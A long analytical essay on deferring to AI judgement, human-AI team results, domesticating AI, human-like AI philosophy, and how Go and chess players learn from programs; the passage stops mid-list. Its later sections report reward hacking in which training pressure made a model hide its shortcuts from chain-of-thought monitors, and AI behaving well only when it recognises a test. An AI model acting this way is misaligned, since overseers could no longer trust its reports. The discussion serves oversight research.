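An *epistemic authority* is a source whose judgement deserves special weight on some question. The philosopher Benjamin Lange explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that Alvin Goldman thinks an authority must have beliefs and reasons, while Rico Hauswald thinks it need only be better placed to know. Christoph Jäger adds that the person who defers must correctly recognise that the source can help her. On his account, an unrecognised but brilliant diagnostician is not yet an authority for anyone.

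Lange finds it intuitive that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject accounts of authority that require beliefs. That seems too quick, since Goldman could reply that such systems are merely useful. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski allows that even a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for her. But she thinks trust between people makes human authority stronger, and that this is why obeying a person can seem to threaten our independence when following a navigation system doesn't.

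The doctor can check the program's record, as she could a calculator's, without deciding whether it has beliefs. But the program's being more reliable than she is would not be enough to justify her in believing what it says. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to get a certain question wrong, and Sue, a second-year student who is only slightly less likely to. Al can do no better than copy Sue, yet his belief would not be justified. If someone asked him how he knew, it would not be enough to say that his other methods were even worse.

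### Replacing one's own reasons

*Preemption* means letting an authority's judgement replace your own reasons instead of adding to them. Joseph Raz developed the idea for practical authority, such as a government's, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. On the rival *total evidence view*, the authority's judgement is a strong reason that you weigh with your other reasons.

The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz imagined someone deciding whether to sell shares. He knows only that a financial expert makes the right decision more often than he does. If he always follows her, he will be wrong only as often as she is. If he gives his own judgement enough weight to prevail sometimes, he will be wrong at his own higher rate in those cases. So he does worse by compromising than by always following her.

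The numbers are easy to work out for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time and a machine 95 per cent, and that their errors are independent, so that a question that defeats one is no more likely than any other to defeat the other. Out of 100 questions, we should expect:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 19 | 1 |

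The person and the machine disagree on 23 questions, and the machine is right on 19 of those, or about 83 per cent. If the person keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements and takes the machine's in the rest, she will be right on 87.5 questions on average (76 plus half of 23). That is better than she would do alone but much worse than the 95 she would get by always following the machine.

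However, she can do better than choosing at random. If she overrides the machine in three of the four disagreements where it is wrong, and in only one of the 19 where it is right, she will be right on 97 questions. At best she could reach 99. Overriding helps whenever more than half of her overrides are correct. She is right in only about 17 per cent of their disagreements, so feeling sure of her own answer is not enough. She needs evidence that the machine is wrong in a particular case, such as a smudge on the scan that it may have mistaken for a tumour.

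The result also depends on the errors being independent. If the machine's five errors all fell on questions that the person also got wrong, they would disagree on only 15 questions, the machine would be right on all of them, and she could never improve on its answers. A machine whose mistakes are unlike ours is therefore a better partner. When its errors are independent of the person's, an answer they agree on is right about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent when she shares all its errors.

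### Suspending judgement

Keren agrees that we should often let an authority's judgement replace our own reasons, but he objects to using Raz's argument to show it. An investor has to sell or not sell, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the person in the example suspended judgement whenever she and the machine disagreed, she would hold one false belief instead of five. She would also give up 19 true beliefs to avoid four false ones, which is worth doing only if a false belief is nearly five times as bad as a true one is good.

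Zagzebski replied that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that you will still do better by following the authority when that happens. She accepted that someone who hates falsehood more than he loves truth might reasonably withhold belief more often. Her reply works for an expert who admits when the evidence is inconclusive, but not for a program that has to label every scan as either clear or suspicious.

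### Evidence the expert has already weighed

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives another argument for preemption. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the idea that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience supports that idea, but Einstein had the same kind of experience and took it into account. If Sara now weighs hers against his conclusion, she may count the same evidence twice or make a mistake that he avoided. His judgement therefore gives her a reason to set her own evidence aside.

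Grundmann says this holds only if Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is speaking outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. He also says we may not reject an expert's judgement just because it seems absurd. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer and held at an even height all the way round, most people would guess that it would barely leave the ground, but it would be 1.9 metres up. Grundmann thinks we need independent grounds to reject an expert's judgement, such as the opinions of other experts in the field.

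The argument has less force when an expert agrees with us. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger objects that preemption gives especially bad results here. If a student has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it, it would be odd for her to stop basing her belief on the proof. Dormandy argues that combining an authority's word with one's own reasons can lead to the truth just as well as preemption, and in some ways better. *To preempt or not to preempt* rejects both the policy of always adding the authority's reasons to one's own and the policy of always replacing one's own with them. That fits the numerical example, in which the person should usually follow the machine but does best if she can recognise some of its errors.

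### Lange's objections and his four conditions

Lange sees why preemption is attractive for AI, since a machine doesn't get tired and may be far more accurate than any person. But he thinks that three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine:

- *Uncritical deference.* Every authority sometimes overlooks things that a layperson knows. A machine's record may be so good that people assume it has already taken everything they know into account.
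- *Entrenchment.* Preemption can trap people in a community that has taught them to trust the wrong authority. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can also shape what people see, and because it lacks the hesitation and inconsistency that might give a human authority away.
- *Loss of one's own grounds.* A doctor who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained output has nothing to put in their place, so she depends on the machine without understanding the case.

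The point about hesitation applies less well to chatbots, which now often show what look like second thoughts, though these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The last objection is about understanding, so it doesn't refute the claim that the doctor would be right more often if she simply followed the program. But the objection matters if she then has to treat the patient, because she will need to know more than whether there is a tumour.

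Lange therefore defends a total evidence view on which a person should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making certain errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or machine disagrees.
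4. The person has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

In practice, Lange's advice is close to Grundmann's. Both make exceptions for evidence that the authority lacks and for questions outside its field, and a doctor who finds that none of Lange's conditions applies will agree with the program on either view. The views differ more over what she does with her own reasons. Lange wants her to keep using them so that she can notice when a condition does apply. He thinks few current AI systems deserve this default trust, though some narrow medical imaging programs come close, because testers have validated them thoroughly and clinicians have a way to question odd results.

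### Applying the conditions when the reasoning is opaque

The doctor can check some of these conditions without knowing how the program works. If the program's developers tested it only on adults, a child's scan is outside its domain. She can also compare its past outputs with biopsy results. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites Alex London's argument that doctors already do something similar with drugs. Sometimes nobody knows exactly how a drug produces its effect, but good clinical studies can show that it works in certain patients.

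The domain is harder to identify for a general chatbot. Current models can do research mathematics and still miscount, so "mathematics" is too broad to count as a domain in which a model has proved reliable, and testers may not know in advance where to draw narrower boundaries. Even a specialised program's domain can be unclear. Lack and colleagues point out that a model good at detecting pneumonia on chest scans may do badly with rarer diseases or other groups of patients.

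A good record can also hide a recurring error. The Go program KataGo had a weakness involving rings of stones that its record hid until a program built to attack it exposed the problem. Evidence about recurring errors in an unfamiliar kind of system therefore has to come partly from people trying to make it fail.

When two machines disagree, a person can suspend judgement without understanding either of them. Their agreement is harder to interpret because most language models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. If they do, the second model adds little. A second opinion from a person or a very different kind of program may be more useful, even if that source is less accurate overall.

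Lange's condition about new evidence seems to require knowing what the machine considered. Sometimes knowing what information it received is enough. A doctor who knows that the program received only the scan can be sure that it didn't take the patient's fever into account. Lange suggests that the doctor could then give the program this information and ask again, or weigh it against the output herself. But if the program had the patient's whole file, she can't easily tell whether it gave the fever proper weight or missed it. If the program is a chatbot, asking it may not settle the question, because models can misdescribe their own methods.

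It is harder still when the machine uses information that people can't perceive. Ophthalmologists can't see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, so one who sees no sign of it has no reason to doubt a network that classifies the photograph as a woman's. If the patient's records list him as a man, she has a strong reason to doubt it. People can therefore apply the conditions to opaque machines mainly where they have information or tests that don't depend on following the machine's reasoning.

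### What happens when people use the advice

Experiments suggest that people often fail to give a machine's advice the right weight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare different tasks, it expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

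When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. The combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI was the better of the two. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who always copied the AI would have matched its accuracy, so where accuracy was the measure and the combination did worse, people must have overridden the AI too often when it was right.

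Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If each question had two possible answers and the errors were independent, people must have settled about 86 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly for the birds. For the hotel reviews they settled only about 60 per cent correctly, compared with the 69 per cent they would have achieved by always siding with the AI. This is awkward for Lange's view, because the people who most need to defer are also the worst at recognising when they shouldn't.

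Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only a small part of the agents' work. Still, finding the same pattern with much more capable systems is striking.

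People and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of a task. This makes sense, because someone who divides the work in advance doesn't have to decide case by case whether to trust the machine. But the researchers caution that experiments with a division of labour may have differed in other ways too.

People can also trust a machine far too much. In five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer questions or say that they didn't know. With AI advice, they almost never said they didn't know and were more confident, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this.

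These experiments show that people neglected the option Keren recommends when they most needed it. They don't show how often people make mistakes with a good system, because the researchers used advice that was mostly wrong. The effect of payment suggests that people could use their own judgement but were less willing to. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), likewise found that people who followed AI recommendations without scrutinising them made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

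### Whether seeing the reasoning helps

Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and companies often show users these steps or a summary of them. Lack and colleagues argue that showing these steps makes a system look like a thinker, and therefore like something one could defer to. In their view, people defer when they also believe that the system is more expert or intelligent than they are. They don't claim that looking like a thinker increases deference by itself. We know that other people think, but we wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a dose of medicine.

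Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment of their own, but they cite studies of other kinds of explanation. In one, medical AI gave explanations that contradicted known facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more inclined to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs.

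Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. Explanations could have this benefit and still lead people to trust the machine when it is wrong. If a machine is right on 95 questions out of 100, an explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the machine will usually improve their results, even though they also accept more of the five wrong answers. So the test Cambria and colleagues propose, of whether explanations help people check answers, needs separate results for the cases where the machine was wrong.

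People may also judge an argument by where they think it came from. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI, without telling them which was which. Participants who had received instruction in logical reasoning gave the AI's text 3.46 on average and the human's 3.78, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those without instruction gave 3.56 and 4.20, a significant difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. At least 90 per cent of each group correctly guessed which text the AI had written.

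Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views about AI influenced their ratings. They may be right, but the study used only one text of each kind, and the human's may simply have been better. A stronger test would give everyone the same text and tell half of them that an AI wrote it. Some of those who preferred the AI's text praised it for citing studies that the AI had made up, which suggests their trust was misplaced.

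### Losing the ability to disagree

Lange worries that experts who always defer to a machine will lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. He argues that his view reduces this danger, because people have to keep using their own judgement to tell whether one of his conditions applies, but he has not measured the effect. The meta-analyses can't answer the question either, since Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Answering it would take the kind of long-term study Cambria and colleagues want, with a comparison group of people who had never used the machine.

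Suppose that, in the numerical example, the person's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent while the machine's stays at 95. Out of 100 questions, the number on which she is right and the machine is wrong falls only from four to three. But she now disagrees with the machine on 41 questions instead of 23, so its errors are harder to pick out. A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them record their own reading of each scan before they see the program's. This would take time, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on how many of the program's errors the doctors caught and how much harm those errors would have done.

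## Whether AI reasoning should be made to fit human ways

A doctor who can't follow a program's reasoning often can't tell when to overrule it. One remedy is to change the program. Its developers could try to make it read scans the way a radiologist does. They could leave its methods alone and train it to behave acceptably in a hospital, under rules that people set. Or they could build it to be good at what radiologists are bad at, such as staying alert after hundreds of scans. Designers of AI in general have the same three options. They can build machines that think as we do, *domesticate* machines that don't so that they fit safely into human life on human terms, or build different intelligences to complement ours.

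One machine can serve more than one of these aims, just as a guide dog is domesticated and also makes up for its owner's lack of sight. But copying and complementing conflict, because the more closely the program imitates the radiologist, the more of her mistakes it will share and the less she will gain by consulting it.

### Copying human intelligence or complementing it

AI researchers have tried to reproduce human intelligence since the field began. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody has had a good enough reason to. They consider four:

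- *Company.* We would have made our equals and would no longer be alone in the universe.
- *The challenge.* Researchers want to do it because it is hard, as George Mallory wanted to climb Everest "because it is there".
- *Science.* A machine as clever as we are would show us how our own minds work.
- *Work.* Machines could do jobs that are too dangerous, expensive or unpleasant for people.

Dietrich and colleagues' main objection to copying human intelligence is moral. They doubt that anyone could copy it without the rest of human psychology, including its motives and fears, so a real copy would be able to suffer and would probably fear death. A mountaineer chooses to risk her own life, but someone who built such a machine for the challenge would be forcing the risk on the machine. Someone who built it to do unpleasant work would be making a slave. They refuse to rule out machine consciousness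 in advance and treat the possibility as a moral hazard, though they don't claim that machines are or will be conscious.

Dietrich and colleagues ask why anyone would replicate human intelligence, given that humans "are not in short supply". One answer is that particular human skills are often scarce. A hospital with too few radiologists would welcome a program that reads scans only as well as an average radiologist, and the program wouldn't need human traits such as a fear of death. The objection therefore applies only to machines with a human-like psychology.

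They also doubt that copying would teach scientists much. People made fire before they knew any chemistry, but nobody could build something as complicated as a human mind without first understanding it. The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton (2023) describes a near-counterexample in the lecture *After Alignment*. Research on how AI systems detect edges in pictures led scientists to a mechanism in the human brain that they had not identified before and that does much the same job. Nobody had built those systems as copies of a person, though, so the example suggests that we can learn about ourselves from machines without trying to make them human.

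It is also unclear which version of human thinking an AI should copy, because people differ widely in memory, in how vividly they picture things and in their concern for others. Someone brilliant at science may be bad at dealing with people. Few people are typical in every respect. Psychologists often describe personality by five traits, and if these varied independently, only about 15 per cent of people would be within one standard deviation of the average on all five (0.68 to the fifth power). Dietrich and colleagues conclude that "human intelligence" may be no more than a loose summary of abilities that most people have to some extent.

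People rarely think unaided. They use notebooks, laptops and one another. Dietrich and colleagues therefore propose that AI should improve the partnership between a human intelligence and some "other intelligence", without replacing the human. Machines have been most useful where people are weak. The first computers did long calculations, which most people do slowly and badly, and autopilots keep monitoring the flight and react to trouble faster than most pilots. A future assistant might counteract our habit of clinging to beliefs despite the evidence. To work in a team, such a machine would have to notice when a problem was too hard for it, know enough about its colleagues' minds to ask the right one for help, and explain what it was doing.

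A partner whose mistakes differ from ours is more likely to catch ours. But this difference helps only if people know which partner to believe on a given question, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that they often don't.

Dietrich and colleagues' own moral objection may also apply to the machines they want, which would have something like empathy and care about the goals of those they work with. A machine that really cared whether a project succeeded might suffer if the project failed. If "caring" means only behaving helpfully, the objection doesn't apply, but then a well-trained machine with no inner life would do just as well.

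### The case for domestication

Luise Müller, a political philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, made the case for domesticating AI in 2022. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Theories of how people should treat one another assume that people are moral equals, that they can be harmed, and that they can act on moral reasons.
2. None of this is true of AI agents. Adults and children differ in vulnerability and moral maturity, but only in degree, whereas people and AI agents differ in kind. Müller calls this *deep agential diversity*.
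3. Engineers might try to remove the difference by building a "moral machine" with the moral abilities of a person. They would fail, because an AI agent can't step back from a rule and ask whether people ought to have it.
4. They could aim lower and build a machine that merely follows moral rules. They might succeed, but the difference would remain, because people also argue about the rules and reform them.
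5. People already live safely with domesticated animals, which follow rules without understanding them. So we should accept the difference and treat AI agents in a similar way.

Müller distinguishes *moral competence*, the ability to adjust one's behaviour to rules that protect others, from *moral agency*, which also requires judging the rules and acting on them for the right reasons. A dog trained not to bite the postman is morally competent but not a moral agent, because it has no idea that biting him would be wrong. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing people. That now seems absurd, and we hold the owner responsible instead.

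On this view, people alone would decide what AI agents may do, and some person or company would always be liable for any damage the agents cause. The strictness of the rules would depend on the kind of system, the setting, and how much its users rely on it. A robot that looks after people with dementia would need tighter limits than a factory robot that staff control closely. If nobody could keep a certain kind of system safe, governments should ban it, as they ban some dangerous animals. People should also make decisions that need real moral judgement themselves.

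The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require machines to think as we do. Bryson (2026) similarly observes in *Limits of Autonomy* that parrots take part morally in human households but will never take part in human law. But not everyone who compares machines with dogs reaches Müller's conclusion. John Sullins, one of Dietrich's co-authors, had earlier made the comparison in a paper on when robots are moral agents. Balogh (2019) disputes in *Probing Networked Agency* that his comparison justifies holding robots responsible.

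### How AI differs from dogs

Domesticated animals are not cleverer than their keepers. A bull is far stronger than a farmer, but the farmer can foresee what the bull will do and build a gate. Suppose Nagel's species of permanent nine-year-olds tried to keep adult humans as working animals. They might manage for a while if they controlled the food, but the adults would understand the locks, the rules and their keepers better than the keepers themselves did. Dog breeders could also trust what they saw when they chose the tamest puppy, because a puppy doesn't behave gently in order to be chosen, whereas an AI system might behave well only when it recognises a test.

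So domestication is better suited to a program that reads scans than to a system that can outplan its owners. Müller's liability rule would still make sense for the more capable system, since it gives the owners a reason to be careful, but it would help little after a disaster too large for anyone to compensate for.

Müller also assumes that AI agents have no interests and so don't matter morally for their own sake. She infers that people may leave all the burdens of a shared task to the AI agents and keep all the benefits, which she wouldn't say about dogs. Dietrich and colleagues would reject this assumption because they think it is too early to rule out conscious machines. Bryson worries about the opposite mistake. She argues that if even expert engineers can fool themselves into thinking that we owe a chatbot moral consideration, we have no protection against negligent or malevolent products.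 For example, a company might design a chatbot to plead with customers who try to cancel their subscriptions.

Müller's argument would still hold if machines turned out to have interests, except for her conclusion about burdens. People set rules for dogs while also owing them food, medical care and perhaps retirement from work.

Her comparison with dogs is most dated when it comes to rules. She was writing about systems such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A dog can't object to how a rule is worded, but a current chatbot can explain that a hospital's privacy rule would stop a nurse from warning a patient's wife about an infection, propose an exception, and answer objections to it. Müller could reply that producing a criticism is different from caring whether the rule is right. That difference matters if we are deciding whether to trust the machine or give it a vote, but the criticism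 may be sound whatever produced it. People could listen to a machine's arguments about the rules and still keep the right to make the rules.

A system that discusses a rule well may still not follow it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training for reward can lead a model to treat safety rules as obstacles, even if it shows a good understanding of them when asked. Müller has since said in a talk that she now thinks AI agents may have become morally competent, but that their competence is "fickle" because they can comply on the surface without behaving ethically. She suggests that making them safe will require a new conception of AI agents as partly constituted by norms. If she is right, the kind of training that works for dogs may not be enough for AI.

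### Carlsmith's case for human-like philosophy

In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith wants AI to do philosophy the way humans do. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. By philosophy he means here working out how a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case. Philosophers compare a general principle with their judgements about examples and adjust both until they fit together. Through this process, someone who thought eating meat was fine may decide that it is wrong. AI systems will often have to reason in a similar way, because they will face situations that neither their training nor human practice has prepared them for.

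Carlsmith calls this philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because some of the questions may have no correct answer. Aliens would probably come to agree with us about mathematics, but they might not agree about whether doctors may experiment on pigs, because there are several reasonable ways to extend our moral ideas to that case. We may care about one of those ways simply because it is ours. People differ too, and Carlsmith takes no strong position on whose way of reflecting an AI should follow. He wants it to reason in ways that the people concerned would endorse on reflection. Its internal computation could still be very unlike a person's, just as a model can add correctly without carrying a 1.

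His main example is manipulation. Almost everyone objects to brainwashing, but few people could say exactly when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. A highly capable AI would face that question constantly, because it could predict our reactions to its words far better than parents can predict a child's or advertisers a customer's. Often it couldn't settle the matter by asking us, because there might be no time or the situation might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Asking could also be manipulative, because if the AI knows that people will say yes to one wording and no to another, it decides the answer by choosing the wording.

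Mistakes about moral questions would be hard to detect, since nobody can check a moral judgement against events as one checks a forecast. Carlsmith points out that even learning what people come to agree on doesn't tell us whether they are right. Whether we can trust an AI's answer therefore depends largely on how the AI reached it. Carlsmith expects very advanced systems to know how people would extend their concepts, so he mainly worries about whether they will be disposed to reason that way themselves.

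Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, partly because machines can presumably imitate whatever enables people to know things about philosophy. This supports Carlsmith's view that machines will be capable of good philosophy, but a machine that can imitate a scrupulous philosopher might not do so when it matters.

Carlsmith doesn't think AI has to be like humans in every way. A machine with a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might still be honest in every case that matters. People also don't need subtle philosophy to see that a machine shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. He suggests that developers first build systems that avoid these obvious wrongs, then use them to work on the harder questions. Questions about manipulation may need answers sooner, because researchers will already be taking advice from those systems.

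What people would endorse on reflection depends on who guides the reflection, a problem with his standard that he only partly addresses. A skilled enough speaker might lead the same person to either of two opposite conclusions and leave her satisfied both times. Ruling this out means requiring that nobody manipulate her while she reflects, but manipulation is the concept the AI was supposed to work out. Parents have the same problem when they try to raise children to think for themselves, so it may not be fatal. But it means that human approval is not an independent test of whether an AI has manipulated people.

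Dale and Saad raise a more basic doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Carlsmith can answer that he is asking for what people would endorse after reflection, which may be much better than what they want now. Some slave owners would surely have been ashamed after honest reflection, but it is hard to be confident that all of them would have been. Dale and Saad accept that it isn't obvious what else we should align AI with.

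### Whether fitting AI to us limits what it can become

Bratton thinks that asking machine intelligence to align with "human wishes and self-image" may obscure how intelligence as a whole could develop. He calls the belief that AI is, or ought to be, modelled on human beings *Reflectionism*. In his view, the most valuable things we could learn from AI are those that don't fit easily into our present ideas, and we may miss them if we insist that it think as we imagine we do. He gives the example of climate change, which people came to understand through sensors around the planet and simulations on supercomputers, and then had to respond to politically. He wants alignment to go in both directions, so that AI fits human wisdom and human culture changes in response to what AI discovers. He calls alignment research necessary but insufficient.

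Bratton also notices an apparent contradiction between two public complaints about AI, that it reflects human prejudices and that it departs from human values. Both can be true of the same system, because people don't always live up to their own values. For example, a program that learns from a firm's past hiring decisions may copy prejudices that the firm sincerely condemns. So making AI fit human ways can mean copying what people do or meeting the standards they accept. Carlsmith is asking for AI that meets those standards.

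People are also entitled to protect their own interests, as Williams's resisters did against the benevolent aliens, and as Klowden and Tao do by putting human concerns first. Bratton's example shows how they can do so without refusing to learn. We can use simulations to learn how fast the planet is warming, and it would be foolish to adjust them to suit our wishes. People can still decide for themselves how much cheap travel to give up for the sake of those who live near the sea.

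It is harder to say who loses if intelligence never develops in some direction. If machines have no interests, the losers are the people and animals who would have benefited from the machines' discoveries, and people can weigh that loss against the risks. If some existing machines do have interests, they may have grounds to object to the limits on them, but a mind that nobody builds does not.

The scale of AI could make the conflict more serious. In a 2026 lecture, *What is Agency?*, Bratton asks what a "society" would be if it had eight billion human minds and a trillion human-level artificial minds, or 125 for each person. If each machine's interests counted as much as a person's, human interests would make up less than 1 per cent of the total. That is a reason to think hard before creating such machines.

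### Reasoning that people can read

A more modest demand is that machines should reason in language that people can read. The steps that many models write before answering can be part of how they reach the answer, because a model can refer back to them on a long problem, as a pupil does with rough notes. Someone who reads these steps may spot a mistake or a trick that the answer doesn't show. In *CoT Monitoring*, researchers at OpenAI found that a weaker model could read a stronger one's reasoning and catch it cheating at programming tasks, and that this could work far better than watching only its actions and outputs.

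An AI's reasoning can be written in plain English even if the computation behind each word is nothing like a person's. The steps it writes may also be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1, for example, was readable but false. Explaining a finished result is a separate task, since someone can rewrite a machine's proof so that mathematicians understand it without describing how the machine found it.

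An obvious way to improve a model's written reasoning is to reward the good steps in training and penalise the bad ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence that this can go wrong. Google analysed one small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The analysis looked for shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A model might, for example, write a program that passes the tests without doing what the tests were meant to check. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, three things changed during the training:

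- The model used words about shortcuts 61 per cent less often.
- Features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, from 100 to 126. The model would have left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so it was probably also writing less about each one. Anyone who judged the training only by what the model wrote would have thought that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had probably become more common.

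Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the model's reasoning. In that run the model kept talking about shortcuts about as often, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in such talk. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway because training encourages any trick that earns reward. One small run can't show that such training always backfires, and the OpenAI researchers found that light pressure could improve a model's behaviour.

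If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning looked strange, they might get reasoning that looked human while the underlying process stayed as strange as before. Similarly, a pupil who loses marks whenever she writes "I guessed" will soon stop writing it, but may go on guessing. The developers would also lose a useful warning that the process was strange.

The training pressure may have made Google's model more human-like in one respect, since people also cut corners and are more likely to hide it if they expect punishment. But an overseer needs the written steps to be accurate, and they could be human-like without being accurate. An odd step that affected the answer is more useful to her than a familiar one that didn't.

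Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts because the solutions showed signs of them. Nobody has an equivalent check for the kind of philosophy Carlsmith wants. He suggests training AI on excellent examples of human philosophy and having skilled people evaluate its reasoning. Both methods could reward a model for writing what sounds like good philosophy. It might learn to produce a thoughtful paragraph about the wrongs of manipulation and still choose its words to persuade the reader. Carlsmith also recommends tools for examining what happens inside a model, which could help distinguish good reasoning from writing that only sounds like it. However, the tools Lindsey and colleagues used explained only a small part of what their model did.

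## How people take up machine reasoning in Go, chess and mathematics

People can adopt a machine's reasoning more or less as it is and let their own practice change. This report calls that *integration*, as opposed to domestication, which changes the machine to suit people. Professional Go players have been integrating machine reasoning since March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

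### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. They traditionally put their early stones on the third line from the edge to secure territory, or on the fourth to gain influence over the centre. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played on the fifth line, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players usually considered such a move too generous, because it let the opponent build territory underneath. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Later in the game the stone turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won.

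AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. For move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, the estimate was about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway because it had also learned, from games against itself, which positions tend to win, and its search found that this move led to good positions. People can still find moves that they almost never play. In the fourth game, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had given about the same chance, and AlphaGo went on to lose.

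Memorising move 37 is of little use because the same position will almost never come up again, but other moves were easier to copy. Textbooks had warned against invading a corner very early in the game, because the invader gets a little territory while the opponent gets a strong wall facing the centre. Programs invaded early anyway, and professionals soon followed. The programs often left out an exchange of moves that people had always added at the end, and the wall is weaker without it. Players can copy the early invasion without understanding it, but they show some understanding if they know why programs leave out the exchange and can tell when to include it.

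### What Go players learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the effect on professional play. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021 and used a superhuman program to evaluate each move. The program estimated the player's chance of winning after her move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference between the two estimates meant a better decision. The evaluation took 58 billion simulated continuations, about 10,000 for each move.

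The quality of professional Go players' moves had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly once superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to make moves not found in any earlier recorded game more often. These new moves improved too, so players were not just trying new things for the sake of novelty.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson reports a calculation by Shin's group that memorising the programs' moves could account for about 40 per cent of the players' improvement. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than those professionals used to play. If the calculation is right, players also learned something general enough to use where they had no example to follow.

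The study has no control group of professionals who never saw the programs. Other changes, such as better training for young players, could have contributed to the improvement, though they would not explain its timing. The program used to judge the players was also from the same family as the ones they were learning from, so it may have rated their play higher for resembling its own. This is less of a concern because such programs beat every human player, but they still misjudge some positions with rings of stones.

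### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract a program's ideas and teach them. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any ideas it has did not come from human games. The method had four steps:

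1. *Find candidates.* AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for weighted sums of these numbers that were consistently higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along a slightly worse line it rejected. They treated each such sum as a possible concept.
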